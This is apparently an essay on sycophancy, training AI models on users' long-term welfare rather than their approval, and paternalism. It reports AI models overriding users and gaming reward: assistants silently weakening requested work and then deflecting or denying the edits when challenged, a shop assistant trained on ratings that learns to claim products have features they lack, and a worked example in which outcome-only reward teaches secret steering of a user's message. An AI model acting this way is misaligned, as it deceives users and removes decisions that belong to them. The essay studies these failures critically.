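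All these companies also benefit when people like their assistants and keep using them. In the Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since an hour with an assistant can be well spent. But, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model, a company can't tell from the length of a visit whether the user benefited. OpenAI therefore needs another measure of benefit to tell which hours to discourage and whether it is keeping its promise.

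OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about how long people spent on ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came to do. It said it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a doubtful sign of usefulness in personal matters, because participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to an assistant that endorsed their behaviour, even though it left them less willing to make amends.

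OpenAI openly says that feedback from users who missed GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company had withdrawn GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update had become notorious for flattery, and then brought it back. In a notice about the model's final retirement, OpenAI explains that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Making a product warmer because customers asked for it isn't sinister, and warmth doesn't require false agreement. But those customers judged the model by how the conversations felt, and they had little way of knowing how a less agreeable assistant would have affected their lives.

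Restraint may hurt AI companies commercially. The essay *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a *New York Times* report by Kashmir Hill, according to which OpenAI made ChatGPT safer but people used it less as a result. Usage could have fallen because the company removed something people valued or because some of them lost a bad habit. Total usage doesn't show which happened, and the drop hurts the company either way.

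OpenAI partly relies on competition to protect users. Its 2025 Spec gives businesses that build on its models wide latitude, because OpenAI trusts that those that restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. Competition may discourage assistants from refusing reasonable requests, since users notice refusals, but it is less effective against flattery, which users often mistake for good advice.

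### Published aims and trained behaviour

A published aim may differ from what the training process actually rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In March 2026 it said that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, and gave four reasons for the gap:

- Training may lag behind changes to the Spec.
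- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that the Spec rules out.
- No training process can cover every situation that arises in use.
- A model may produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

The last reason matters a great deal for sycophancy. A model might learn to criticise essays honestly because its graders checked essays, and still tell people they are right about their marriages. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, described a similar problem in December 2026, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly.

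OpenAI has tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec, using a small set of examples chosen to cover as many of its requirements as possible. It reports that the later GPT-5 models had compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s, and that part of the improvement over older models came from judging the older models by rules written after they were trained. An overall score is weak evidence of how a model handles family quarrels, because a model could do well on most of the Spec and still regularly fail the few requirements that matter to Dana.

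Models can also depart from published aims by overriding users rather than flattering them. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful work requests, such as writing a staff policy or drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. The study measured how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user.

| Model | Work orders silently altered |
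|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The gap was widest in legal work, where the two Claude models altered 70.8% of orders, compared with 19.9% for the others. AlShikh then challenged Claude on 65 of the changes. Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases, and deflected, denied making the edit or kept its caveats in 20.0%.

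Anthropic's constitution doesn't call for this. Claude may decline part of a task, but it should be open about that and not present a watered-down result as what the user asked for. The study didn't examine why the Claude models differed from the rest, so we can't attribute the changes to Anthropic's concern for people's long-term good. Business documents are also very different from personal advice. But if Dana asked an assistant to tidy up her message and it took out the angriest paragraph without telling her, she might send it without realising that it no longer said what she meant. Her sister might well be less hurt, and Dana might even give the assistant a thumbs-up.

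## Can later or more reflective feedback close the gap?

If an assistant secretly softened Dana's message, she might give it a thumbs-up only because she hadn't noticed the change and her sister hadn't replied yet. A developer could still let Dana judge what was good for her, but ask her later, when she knows how things turned out, or get her to think harder before she answers.

### Rating a forecast

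Someone who rates advice right after receiving it has to guess what it will lead to. The assistant has just influenced that guess, so it can earn a higher rating by making the person expect better results, even if the results themselves are no better.

Suppose Dana mainly wants the quarrel to end within a month, and she rates each reply by how likely that seems after reading it. The numbers in this example are invented.

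| | Chance Dana expects | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 80% | 20% |
| Reply B | 40% | 50% |

In ratings given the same day, A wins 80 to 40. If we ask many people in Dana's position a month later, B wins 50 to 20. Training on the immediate ratings pushes the assistant to raise people's expectations, while training on the later ratings pushes it to improve their chances. Raising expectations is usually much easier because it takes only a confident sentence.

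*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the foresight value of a conversation from its hindsight value. The foresight value is the benefit users expect, given what they believe when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts from what users then do.

Making people live with bad advice so that they can rate it would be slow and often unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences and show them to raters before they rate the advice, a method they call hindsight simulation. The simulation may be inaccurate. But if it ignores the assistant's own claims about what will happen, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

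### A shop assistant that learns to lie

The main test of the method is an online shop. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three televisions to choose from. The assistant can see each one's price and eight features, though some are unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the assistant.

A large language model plays the customer. It talks to the assistants of two shops, decides what to buy in each, and says which shop served it better. In hindsight simulation, the customer first learns whether the product it chose meets its requirement, and then compares the shops.

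The researchers trained small open models on 10,000 comparisons in two ways. The first, the usual method, trains a preference model and then uses it for reinforcement learning. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model.

They also calculated each customer's "true utility", meaning how well the customer had actually done. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. The table gives the results for one of the models, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

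| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct optimisation, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct optimisation, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, because no other result scores below zero. Yet customers were almost as satisfied as the scale allows. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. After training with hindsight, it was more likely to say that nothing in the shop was suitable, which may be partly why satisfaction was lower.

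The simulation didn't have to be very good. When the assistant's own small model, rather than one ten times its size, predicted the consequences, true utility after reinforcement learning was still positive, at 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then gave each of 200 people one of two assistants, both trained by direct optimisation. People rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

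| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have rated the two assistants almost equally and slightly preferred the worse one. The result is also encouraging for companies because the more honest assistant lost hardly any approval. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant did lose approval, but it was disagreeing with people's opinions, whereas a shopper has no reason to take it personally when told that a television lacks 8K.

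Training on shopping also improved the assistant's honesty elsewhere. Its average score on tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50. But the training did little to stop it from telling people what they wanted to hear. On a test of how much its answers shifted to suit the user's preferences, its score fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%.

The method also failed in one case. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both a $950 model and a $770 model had. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did, so the customer bought it. It did have adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome gave the customer no reason to complain and didn't reveal the wasted $180. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81.

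That customer learned what had happened but not what would have happened with better advice, and Dana would be in the same position. If her sister forgives her after two miserable months, Dana may be content with reply A and never discover that B could have settled things in a day. Researchers can solve this in the shop by showing the customer the full list of products, but they have no list of the ways Dana's sister might have reacted.

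### Simulating a sister

The shop is about as favourable a setting as the method could have, because the right answer is in a table and the customer learns it at once. Liang and colleagues also got good results with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, but those tests used similar tables.

The simulation would have to run for much longer in Dana's case, because a month may be long enough to judge a television but not a relationship between sisters. Liang and colleagues prove that, if a rater makes only random errors, simulating more of the future brings their judgements closer to those of someone who had seen all of it. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1), where N is the number of steps shown and γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. If a step is a week and γ is 0.9, the first four weeks carry 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of the total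 weight, and the first 30 weeks carry about 96%.

The simulation would also need facts that nobody has given it. Almost all of the system's information about Dana's sister comes from Dana's side of the story. If earlier conversations with the assistant have influenced that story, they will also influence the simulated sister, so the simulation will no longer be independent of what the assistant said.

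Simulated users may also be too quick to admit a mistake. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models playing students with a particular misconception. The models tended to drop it after any feedback, even feedback about a different misconception, and then solve the problem again. After learning that her sister has stopped calling, a simulated Dana might decide that the message was a mistake, while the real Dana might blame her sister.

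Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and it always preferred the same shop as the majority. This is some evidence that the simulation is reliable for shopping, but ten scenarios are few, and none involved a person defending their own conduct.

### A mode that users can choose

Asking real people later avoids having to simulate them. Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Designing the mode requires three decisions, which the paper labels When, Who and How.

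To measure well-being over time, a company could contact willing users days or weeks after they use the assistant and ask about things like regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. It could also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. At first it would use the answers only to evaluate the assistant, and later, if they proved reliable, to train it.

"Who" refers to the people whose interests count. Anderson and colleagues want limits on harm to people outside the conversation, so the interests of Dana's sister would count even if Dana never regretted anything. They would also check whether the assistant affirms some groups of users more readily than others.

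"How" is the assistant's role, which the user picks. A concierge does what the user asks, and might correct the spelling in Dana's message. A collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and might ask Dana what she hopes will happen. A coach challenges the user, and might tell Dana that the last paragraph is cruel. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and Dana could overrule it or switch roles.

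The right role can also change during a conversation. Someone who asks for help with a plan may later mention that they haven't slept for days. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to watch for patterns like this, point them out and offer a different mode.

The main weakness is that people choose the mode themselves. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, most people preferred the validating assistant when given a choice. The people who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to pick it. Those who do pick it may already be more willing to hear criticism, so comparing them with everyone else wouldn't show that coaching had helped. A company could take some of the people who opt in and randomly assign them to different versions of the coach, but that would show only what works for people who wanted a coach.

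Another objection is that follow-ups are noisy and intrusive. To ask Dana in a month about her quarrel, the company has to keep some record of it. Anderson and colleagues accept this and want to collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. They add that measures of engagement already shape people's lives over the long run, without anyone checking the effects.

Denton and colleagues at Google set out a broader programme in November 2026. They sort the evidence on long-term use into four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. In each, they compare AI's immediate value with the possible effects of months or years of use on individuals and society. For example, practising a difficult conversation with an assistant can make someone more confident with the real person, but handing every interpersonal problem to the assistant may weaken the skills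 needed to keep a friend.

They report no experiments and no training method of their own. They propose building ways to turn long-term studies into training objectives and limits on training data, because evidence from such studies now usually arrives after companies have built the model. They still want models to be immediately useful, and they don't want to replace users' preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. Developers would look for cases where short-term and long-term benefits conflict and decide how to balance them.

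### What a follow-up costs

A thumbs-up takes one click, but long-term effects are expensive to detect. The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size, the 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.20, the size of the drop in social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the formula gives about 390 people per version. A company would therefore have to follow nearly 800 people for three weeks to compare two versions of an assistant on one outcome. An effect half as large would need four times as many people. By the same standards, 47 people choosing between replies A and B would be enough to distinguish a 70–30 preference from an even split.

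The comparison slightly understates the value of follow-ups, since a preference model learns from thousands of judgements and no single one has to be conclusive. But the signal is still weak. If developers paired users of the two assistants at random and turned each pair into a training comparison, then with an effect of d = 0.20, about 44% of the comparisons would favour the assistant that is worse on average.

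People sometimes change their preference without learning anything new about the replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of replies, then judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If they switched sides in all the others, the same inconsistency alone would cut reply A's share in the original example from 70% to about 57%. The share fell to 40%, which is more than this noise would explain. To separate noise from the effect of new information, a study needs a second group of people who rate the replies again without learning anything new.

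Dropout can do more damage than noise because it can reverse a result. Suppose reply A serves 50 out of 100 people well, and reply B serves 60 out of another 100 well. Of the people A served well, 80% answer the follow-up, but only 40% of the others do, because many of them have stopped using the assistant. That gives 40 good reports and 20 bad ones, so A appears to have served 67% of people well. If everyone who got B is equally likely to answer, B's figure stays at 60%, and the company trains its assistant to give A, the worse reply.

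The bias can also run the other way, because someone whose problem is solved may have no further use for the assistant and ignore its questions. Paying people to answer and contacting them outside the app would help, but a company can't correct for missing answers without some idea of why they are missing.

### Which reply deserves the credit

Even a perfect follow-up would measure how a user's month went without showing which reply made the difference. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had 12 conversations over three weeks. If each contained eight replies from the assistant, a developer would have to work out how much each of the 96 replies, and everything else that happened in those weeks, contributed to one answer about social satisfaction. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

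Random assignment helps show whether advice caused a later outcome. If a company gives thousands of people one of two styles of advice at random, their other circumstances average out, so any lasting difference between the groups is probably due to the style. But the company still won't know which sentences in the advice to change.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The most expensive comes from comparing whole conversations by how they turned out and favoring those that left people with less regret. This avoids having to work out how much each part of a conversation contributed to the outcome, but it requires collecting outcomes over weeks or months.

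A less demanding option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and then reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that Dana will later be glad of the advice starts at 50%. It falls to 35% after a reply that takes her side, rises to 60% after one that asks about her sister, and ends at 70% after a third. The three replies receive rewards of −15, +25 and +10. If Dana later reports that she is glad, the prediction becomes 100% and a final reward of +30 brings the total to 50. The total depends only on the starting prediction and the actual outcome, so errors in the predictions in between cancel out.

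The cancelling works only if someone measures the outcome. Without the final reward based on that outcome, the assistant's total reward is the final prediction minus the first, so it can gain by writing whatever raises the final prediction. That would recreate the original problem, with the assistant inflating the predictor's estimate instead of the user's expectations.

*RELACE* (2026) divides the credit differently, for AI agents that carry out long tasks. To estimate how much each step mattered without running the task again, the method shows the model the final result and measures how much that changes the probability the model gives to each action it took. But Dana's relationship with her sister doesn't have a definite end or a score, as agents' tasks do, and the result might be due to something her mother said.

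The easiest signal to collect is a short-term measure that predicts later outcomes. Anderson and colleagues suggest checking whether each reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to see another point of view, and keeps sympathy separate from endorsement. There are psychological reasons to expect these qualities to help, but researchers would need to confirm that they do.

In Liang and colleagues' study, satisfaction at the end of the conversation was nearly equal for an assistant that most buyers regretted trusting and one that most didn't, so it would have been poor feedback to train on. Recommender systems have a longer history of such mistakes. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms learned that clicks and likes often diverged from people's longer-term interests and began to optimise for long-term value. But the platforms mostly measured that value by whether people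 kept coming back, which can also be a sign of compulsion.

A measure can predict good outcomes without being a good training target. Patience may lead people both to consider their sister's point of view and to have better relationships, in which case training an assistant to mention the sister more often won't help anyone. A developer would need to show in an experiment that changing the assistant's score on the measure also changes later outcomes. They would need to repeat the experiment after further training, in case the assistant had learned an easier way to score well.

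### Asking a better question

If later feedback is slow and costly, better feedback on the day might be a substitute. The simplest change is to the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Separate groups of nine people answered one of three questions:

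- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes moved people's choices slightly but significantly towards the route that had collected more points so far. Asking about decision-making moved them towards the route with fewer mistakes, but not significantly. In a second version, with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, neither of the new questions shifted choices significantly in the intended direction. One of them significantly shifted choices towards a standard that the researchers had intended a different question to encourage.

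Teaching people how to apply a standard worked better than rewording the question, at least within the same game. Only one of the two lessons carried over to a new game. The researchers suspect that the harder lesson had tired people out.

These were very small groups judging a toy vehicle, and the aim was to make their ratings fit the mathematics of training rather than to make the raters wiser. But the distinction between a good outcome and a good decision also matters when people give feedback in hindsight. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, in which winning is better than losing but buying the ticket is still a mistake. Similarly, Dana's sister could respond badly to a kind message because she has had an awful day. If Dana rates the advice by her sister's response, she will blame it for bad luck. Asking Dana whether the advice was good, given what anyone could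 have known at the time, might reduce that error.

A developer can also get people to think before they judge. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system in which people first comment on a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model then suggests which features may be driving their judgements and which others they might have overlooked. The participants respond, comment on one more example that is hard for the system to classify, and then judge 50 new cases.

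In one study, 21 people decided whether a character in an apple-picking game was behaving respectfully. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. A system that included a reflective conversation predicted their judgements 9–12% more accurately than a version without one.

This shows that a short conversation can help a model learn what a particular person thinks, but not that the person's judgements improved. People gave the 50 judgements after the conversation, so some of the gain in predicting them may have come from the conversation shaping what people thought.

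### The values behind a choice

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) go further and set preferences aside. They define values as what people pay attention to when they choose, excluding anything that matters only as a means to something else. For example, when you pick a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the second check reflects what you care about.

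In their method, a chatbot shows someone a difficult request for advice and interviews them about what a good answer should attend to. If the person offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made. It then writes a "values card", a short list of what to look for. Participants next see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation. One value counts as wiser than another if people who have learned to choose by it no longer need the other, perhaps because it clarifies what was important about the other. The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph", which could guide training.

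They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% said the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people as experts.

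A good result for Dana might be a card about noticing the hurt behind an angry message. People would have written it when calm, without having just read something flattering, so it should depend less on their mood than a thumbs-up does. It could still apply when Dana is furious.

But the researchers didn't train a model on the graph, so we don't know whether doing so would improve its advice. Feeling well represented is also a kind of satisfaction with a conversation, and a chatbot may be good at producing that feeling by restating people's views in attractive language. The method replaces Dana's opinion of a reply with other people's opinions of what matters in such situations. Even if those opinions are generally wise, they can be wrong about her sister.

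### When people stay convinced

Later feedback depends on people recognising a bad outcome. This is easy when a buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution. It is harder if reply A has persuaded Dana that her sister is manipulative, because she then sees a month of silence as more manipulation and is grateful to the assistant for warning her. If she breaks off contact, she may never meet the evidence that would change her mind, however long the developer waits. Claude users who had come to hold false beliefs also rated their conversations more favourably than average.

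The mathematics of hindsight simulation leaves this case out. In Liang and colleagues' definition of benefit, the symbol θ stands for the user's preferences and never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* allows it to change. There, the probability of the next step is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The assistant's action a affects both the next state of the world, s′, and the person's next preferences, θ′. As with Bob's conversion, an event can score badly by Dana's old preferences and well by her new ones. A follow-up a month later records only the score by her new preferences.

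People also defend their choices, even ones they didn't actually make. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain why. In four trials per person, the reply shown as their choice on the explanation page was actually the one they had rejected. People didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials.

One person had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate. In earlier experiments that Wu describes, people caught between a third and a half of such swaps when the answers were about their own moral and political attitudes. Some of the changes lasted, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they said they would vote.

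Dana would surely remember more about her own quarrel than these raters remembered about a stranger's question, and 40% of the raters did show some sign of having noticed. But the result still casts doubt on reflective methods, because they rely on asking people for reasons. If Dana has already taken reply A's advice, asking her why it was right may only help her defend it better. Wu suggests asking people to set out their criteria before they choose, which would at least make it harder to fit the criteria to the choice.

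Using AI raters doesn't avoid the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, apparently because their earlier reasoning was still in their context. But when Wu stated their choice correctly and then put social pressure on them to change it, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

### Matching the method to the problem

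How much these methods can help depends on why a user prefers a reply that serves them worse. The table lists the reasons Dana might do so, with a judgement of how much the methods can help in each case.

| Why liking and benefit part | Simulated hindsight | Real delayed feedback | Reflective feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know what will happen | Good, if the simulation is sound | Good, if she finds out | Weak, since it adds no facts |
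| She knows but cares more about tonight | Some help | Good, since tonight is over | Good |
| Harmless replies add up to harm | Only if it covers the whole series | Good, but hard to trace to a reply | Weak |
| She enjoys the flattery | Some help | Good once the pleasure fades, unless she still believes it | Some help |
| The assistant has changed her beliefs or wants | Poor | Poor | Poor, unless she reflected beforehand |

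The evidence is strongest for simulated hindsight when the user lacks a fact that someone can check. A company could use it now for advice on products, bookings or courses, where people soon discover false claims. The other favourable entries rest more on argument than on trials, because nobody has yet shown that an assistant trained on real follow-ups leaves people better off.

When the assistant may have changed what Dana wants, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on her current approval. Before she starts using the assistant, she could write down how close she wants to be to her sister. The company could compare her with people randomly assigned to a different assistant, and a researcher could ask the sister, with both women's consent, how the relationship is going. If people with a validating assistant came to want less contact with their families than people with a neutral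 one, we would know that the validating assistant had affected what they wanted. But we couldn't learn from either group's ratings whether the change was bad for them.

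## When does training for welfare become paternalism?

If users' approval can't show whether an assistant has harmed them, somebody else has to judge what is good for them, and critics can accuse the company of paternalism. Whether the critics are right depends largely on what the assistant does when its idea of what is good for a user conflicts with what the user asked for.

### What makes an act paternalistic

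The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. You treat someone paternalistically, by doing something or by failing to do it, if:

- you interfere with that person's liberty or autonomy;
- you do so without their consent; and
- you do so only because you believe it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good.

Lying and threatening force clearly count as interference, as does withholding information that someone has a right to. Dworkin gives a harder case, in which a father thinks one of his children is bad with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. Since the first child had no legal claim to the money, it isn't clear that the father has interfered with anything. The same doubt arises when a company withdraws a service it never owed anyone.

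The third condition is about reasons, and a language model may not have any in the relevant sense. We can look instead at why the developer rewarded the behaviour.

Soft paternalists would interfere only with choices that are uninformed or not really voluntary, while hard paternalists would sometimes override informed ones. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because we don't speak his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist might stop him even if he knows.

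This example does less to justify steering a user than it might seem. We may grab the man because we can't talk to him, but an assistant can nearly always tell Dana what the danger is. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes soft paternalism as limited to choices that people did not make in a "substantially voluntary way". Dana is angry, but people often make decisions in anger that are still their own. If any strong feeling or lapse in reasoning made a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit almost everything that hard paternalism does.

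### Five ways to handle Dana's message

Suppose the assistant's best assessment is that Dana's message is unfair and that she will regret sending it. The table applies Dworkin's conditions to five policies, assuming she hasn't agreed to any in advance.

| Policy | Does it interfere with her liberty or autonomy? | Is it paternalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter her | Yes, if it lies about its assessment | Only if the aim is to do her good |
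| Disagree openly, then help | No | No |
| Ask a question first | Not if she can skip it | Only if it withholds help for her own good until she answers |
| Steer her without saying so | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to do her good |
| Refuse to help | Disputed | Possibly, if the aim is to protect her |

Flattery can be more paternalistic than candour, depending on why the assistant was trained to flatter. Lies that an assistant tells a user because they earn a thumbs-up are deceptive but not paternalistic. They become paternalistic if the developer rewarded them to spare people's feelings, like the lies of a doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis to keep a patient from becoming depressed.

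Candour alone doesn't meet the definition, even if Dana dislikes it and the developer rewarded it purely for her good. She gains an opinion and keeps every option she had, including the assistant's help in sending the message. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interference with a person's decision-making. Under that definition, one honest opinion would probably still be acceptable, since it gives Dana something to reason with, but repeating it until she gave in would be harder to defend.

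Steering is different because Dana can't take account of an influence she doesn't know about. The assistant might soften her last paragraph without telling her, much as the Claude models altered work orders in AlShikh's study. Or it might mention only the reasons for waiting. Whether refusal is paternalistic is disputed because Dana can still write the message herself, so she is a bit like the child with no claim to the inheritance. If the assistant refuses for her sister's sake, it isn't acting paternalistically.

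A developer can unintentionally train an assistant to steer people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dana has a 50% chance of being on good terms with her sister a month later if the assistant only polishes her message. Openly disagreeing with her raises the chance to 60%, and secretly softening the message raises it to 75%. A developer who rewards only the outcome will train the assistant to soften messages secretly. To make open disagreement score higher, the developer would have to detect covert steering and deduct more than 15 points for it.

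### The case against deciding for users

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere in their private affairs will probably do it wrongly and in the wrong place. Mill's argument applies with some force to an assistant that knows Dana's sister only through a few angry sentences and doesn't know how many times Dana has already tried being patient. A welfare target is also based on what tends to help people in general, and Dana may be an exception.

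A better-informed assistant could overcome that objection, but Dworkin, in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, finds a second argument in Mill, based on the value of free choice itself. Mill thought a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if some other way would be better in itself. If making our own decisions is part of a good life, an assistant that takes over Dana's decisions removes some of the welfare it was supposed to provide.

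The philosopher Seana Shiffrin developed a related objection in 2000. On her account, paternalists substitute their own judgement for someone else's on matters that are that person's to decide, because they think their own judgement is better. This insults the person even if the paternalist is right and the person benefits, so more accurate predictions would not remove the insult. In her view, an act can also be paternalistic without being meant for the person's own good. An assistant that secretly softened the message to protect the sister would still be taking over Dana's decision.

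Scale makes both problems worse. A friend with mistaken ideas about how to live affects only a few people, and Dana's other friends are probably mistaken in different ways. According to *Who's in Charge?*, ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users. If its developer's idea of a good life suited 95% of them, 40 million people would still get advice that didn't suit them. They might not notice, because many of the people they could ask would be using the same assistant. *Who's in Charge?* also warns that an AI may disempower users if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, however good its intentions.

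The argument from scale covers more than paternalism. Openly disagreeing with Dana isn't paternalistic, but an assistant that gave the same opinion about apologies to hundreds of millions of people could still change how a whole society handles quarrels.

### There is no neutral assistant

Defenders of welfare training can reply that an assistant trained to please also shapes its users, as validation did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings has as much influence as one that trains for welfare, but the direction of that influence depends on people's reactions in the moment. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that preference training avoids the argument from scale, though it doesn't show that the company's idea of welfare is any better than those reactions.

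The company also can't avoid choosing a default. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and whatever it puts there will sell better. An assistant similarly has to mention the sister's point of view or leave it out. But the need for some default doesn't justify every default. A default that Dana can see and change leaves more of the decision to her than one she doesn't know about.

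Consent in advance is a stronger reply, because it means Dworkin's second condition is not met. Under a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises. Dana could likewise tell the assistant on a calm afternoon to make her wait until morning whenever she writes to her sister late at night. The opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would let people consent to more general guidance. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that adults sometimes choose to hand over authority, and is more concerned with cases that lack informed consent or adequate safeguards.

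The arrangement becomes difficult when Dana changes her mind at midnight. It may do very little if she can cancel it with one click, but if she can't, the assistant is overriding what she wants now because of what she wanted earlier. A delay of a few hours that she set herself seems a fair compromise, since it blocks nothing permanently. A clause in the terms of service would not be real consent of this kind. A prediction that she would agree if she knew more would not be either, because the company could be wrong and she would have had no say.

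### Better off as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein tried to design a form of paternalism that leaves people free. Their method, nudging, changes how choices are presented so that people behave differently in a predictable way, but it forbids nothing and doesn't significantly change financial incentives. For example, an employer can enrol everyone in a pension and let them opt out. Nudges are meant to make people better off by their own judgment, so they should help people reach the goals they already have.

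Many nudges, such as warning labels and reminders, aren't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty. Sunstein counts both as nudges, so openly disagreeing with Dana would presumably be a nudge too.

This standard addresses part of Mill's objection because Dana chooses the goal. If she wants to stay close to her sister, the assistant can point out that the message may drive her sister away. But if she has decided to end the relationship, the assistant has to respect that decision, even if its developer thinks family ties are good for people.

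But the standard doesn't specify when Dana should judge. Tonight she may think reply A leaves her better off, and next month she may think reply B does, but by then the assistant may have influenced her judgement. And if Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right, she may have no settled underlying preference that the nudge could serve. Somebody has to choose which of her judgements counts, and that choice gives them some of the power the standard was supposed to leave with her.

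A good goal doesn't always remove the insult, either. Patients are more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A doctor who picks the first wording to get a patient to agree may be serving the patient's goals while exploiting a flaw in their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an influence limits people's autonomy if they would reject it once they knew about it, and it would then stop working. A secretly softened paragraph fails this test. An offer to save the message as a draft until morning should pass, because it can work even when Dana knows why the assistant made it.

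Telling people about a nudge may not weaken it. In a study of end-of-life care, a default had just as much effect when researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults usually work. Public approval is a weaker safeguard than openness. In another series of experiments, people on the left and right mostly supported a type of nudge when the example served their own politics and opposed it when the example served the other side's.

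### The obedient robot

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to study how much better people would do if a machine that could work out what they want acted on that instead of following orders.

In each round, a person orders a robot to do something, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The value of an action to the person is

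R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

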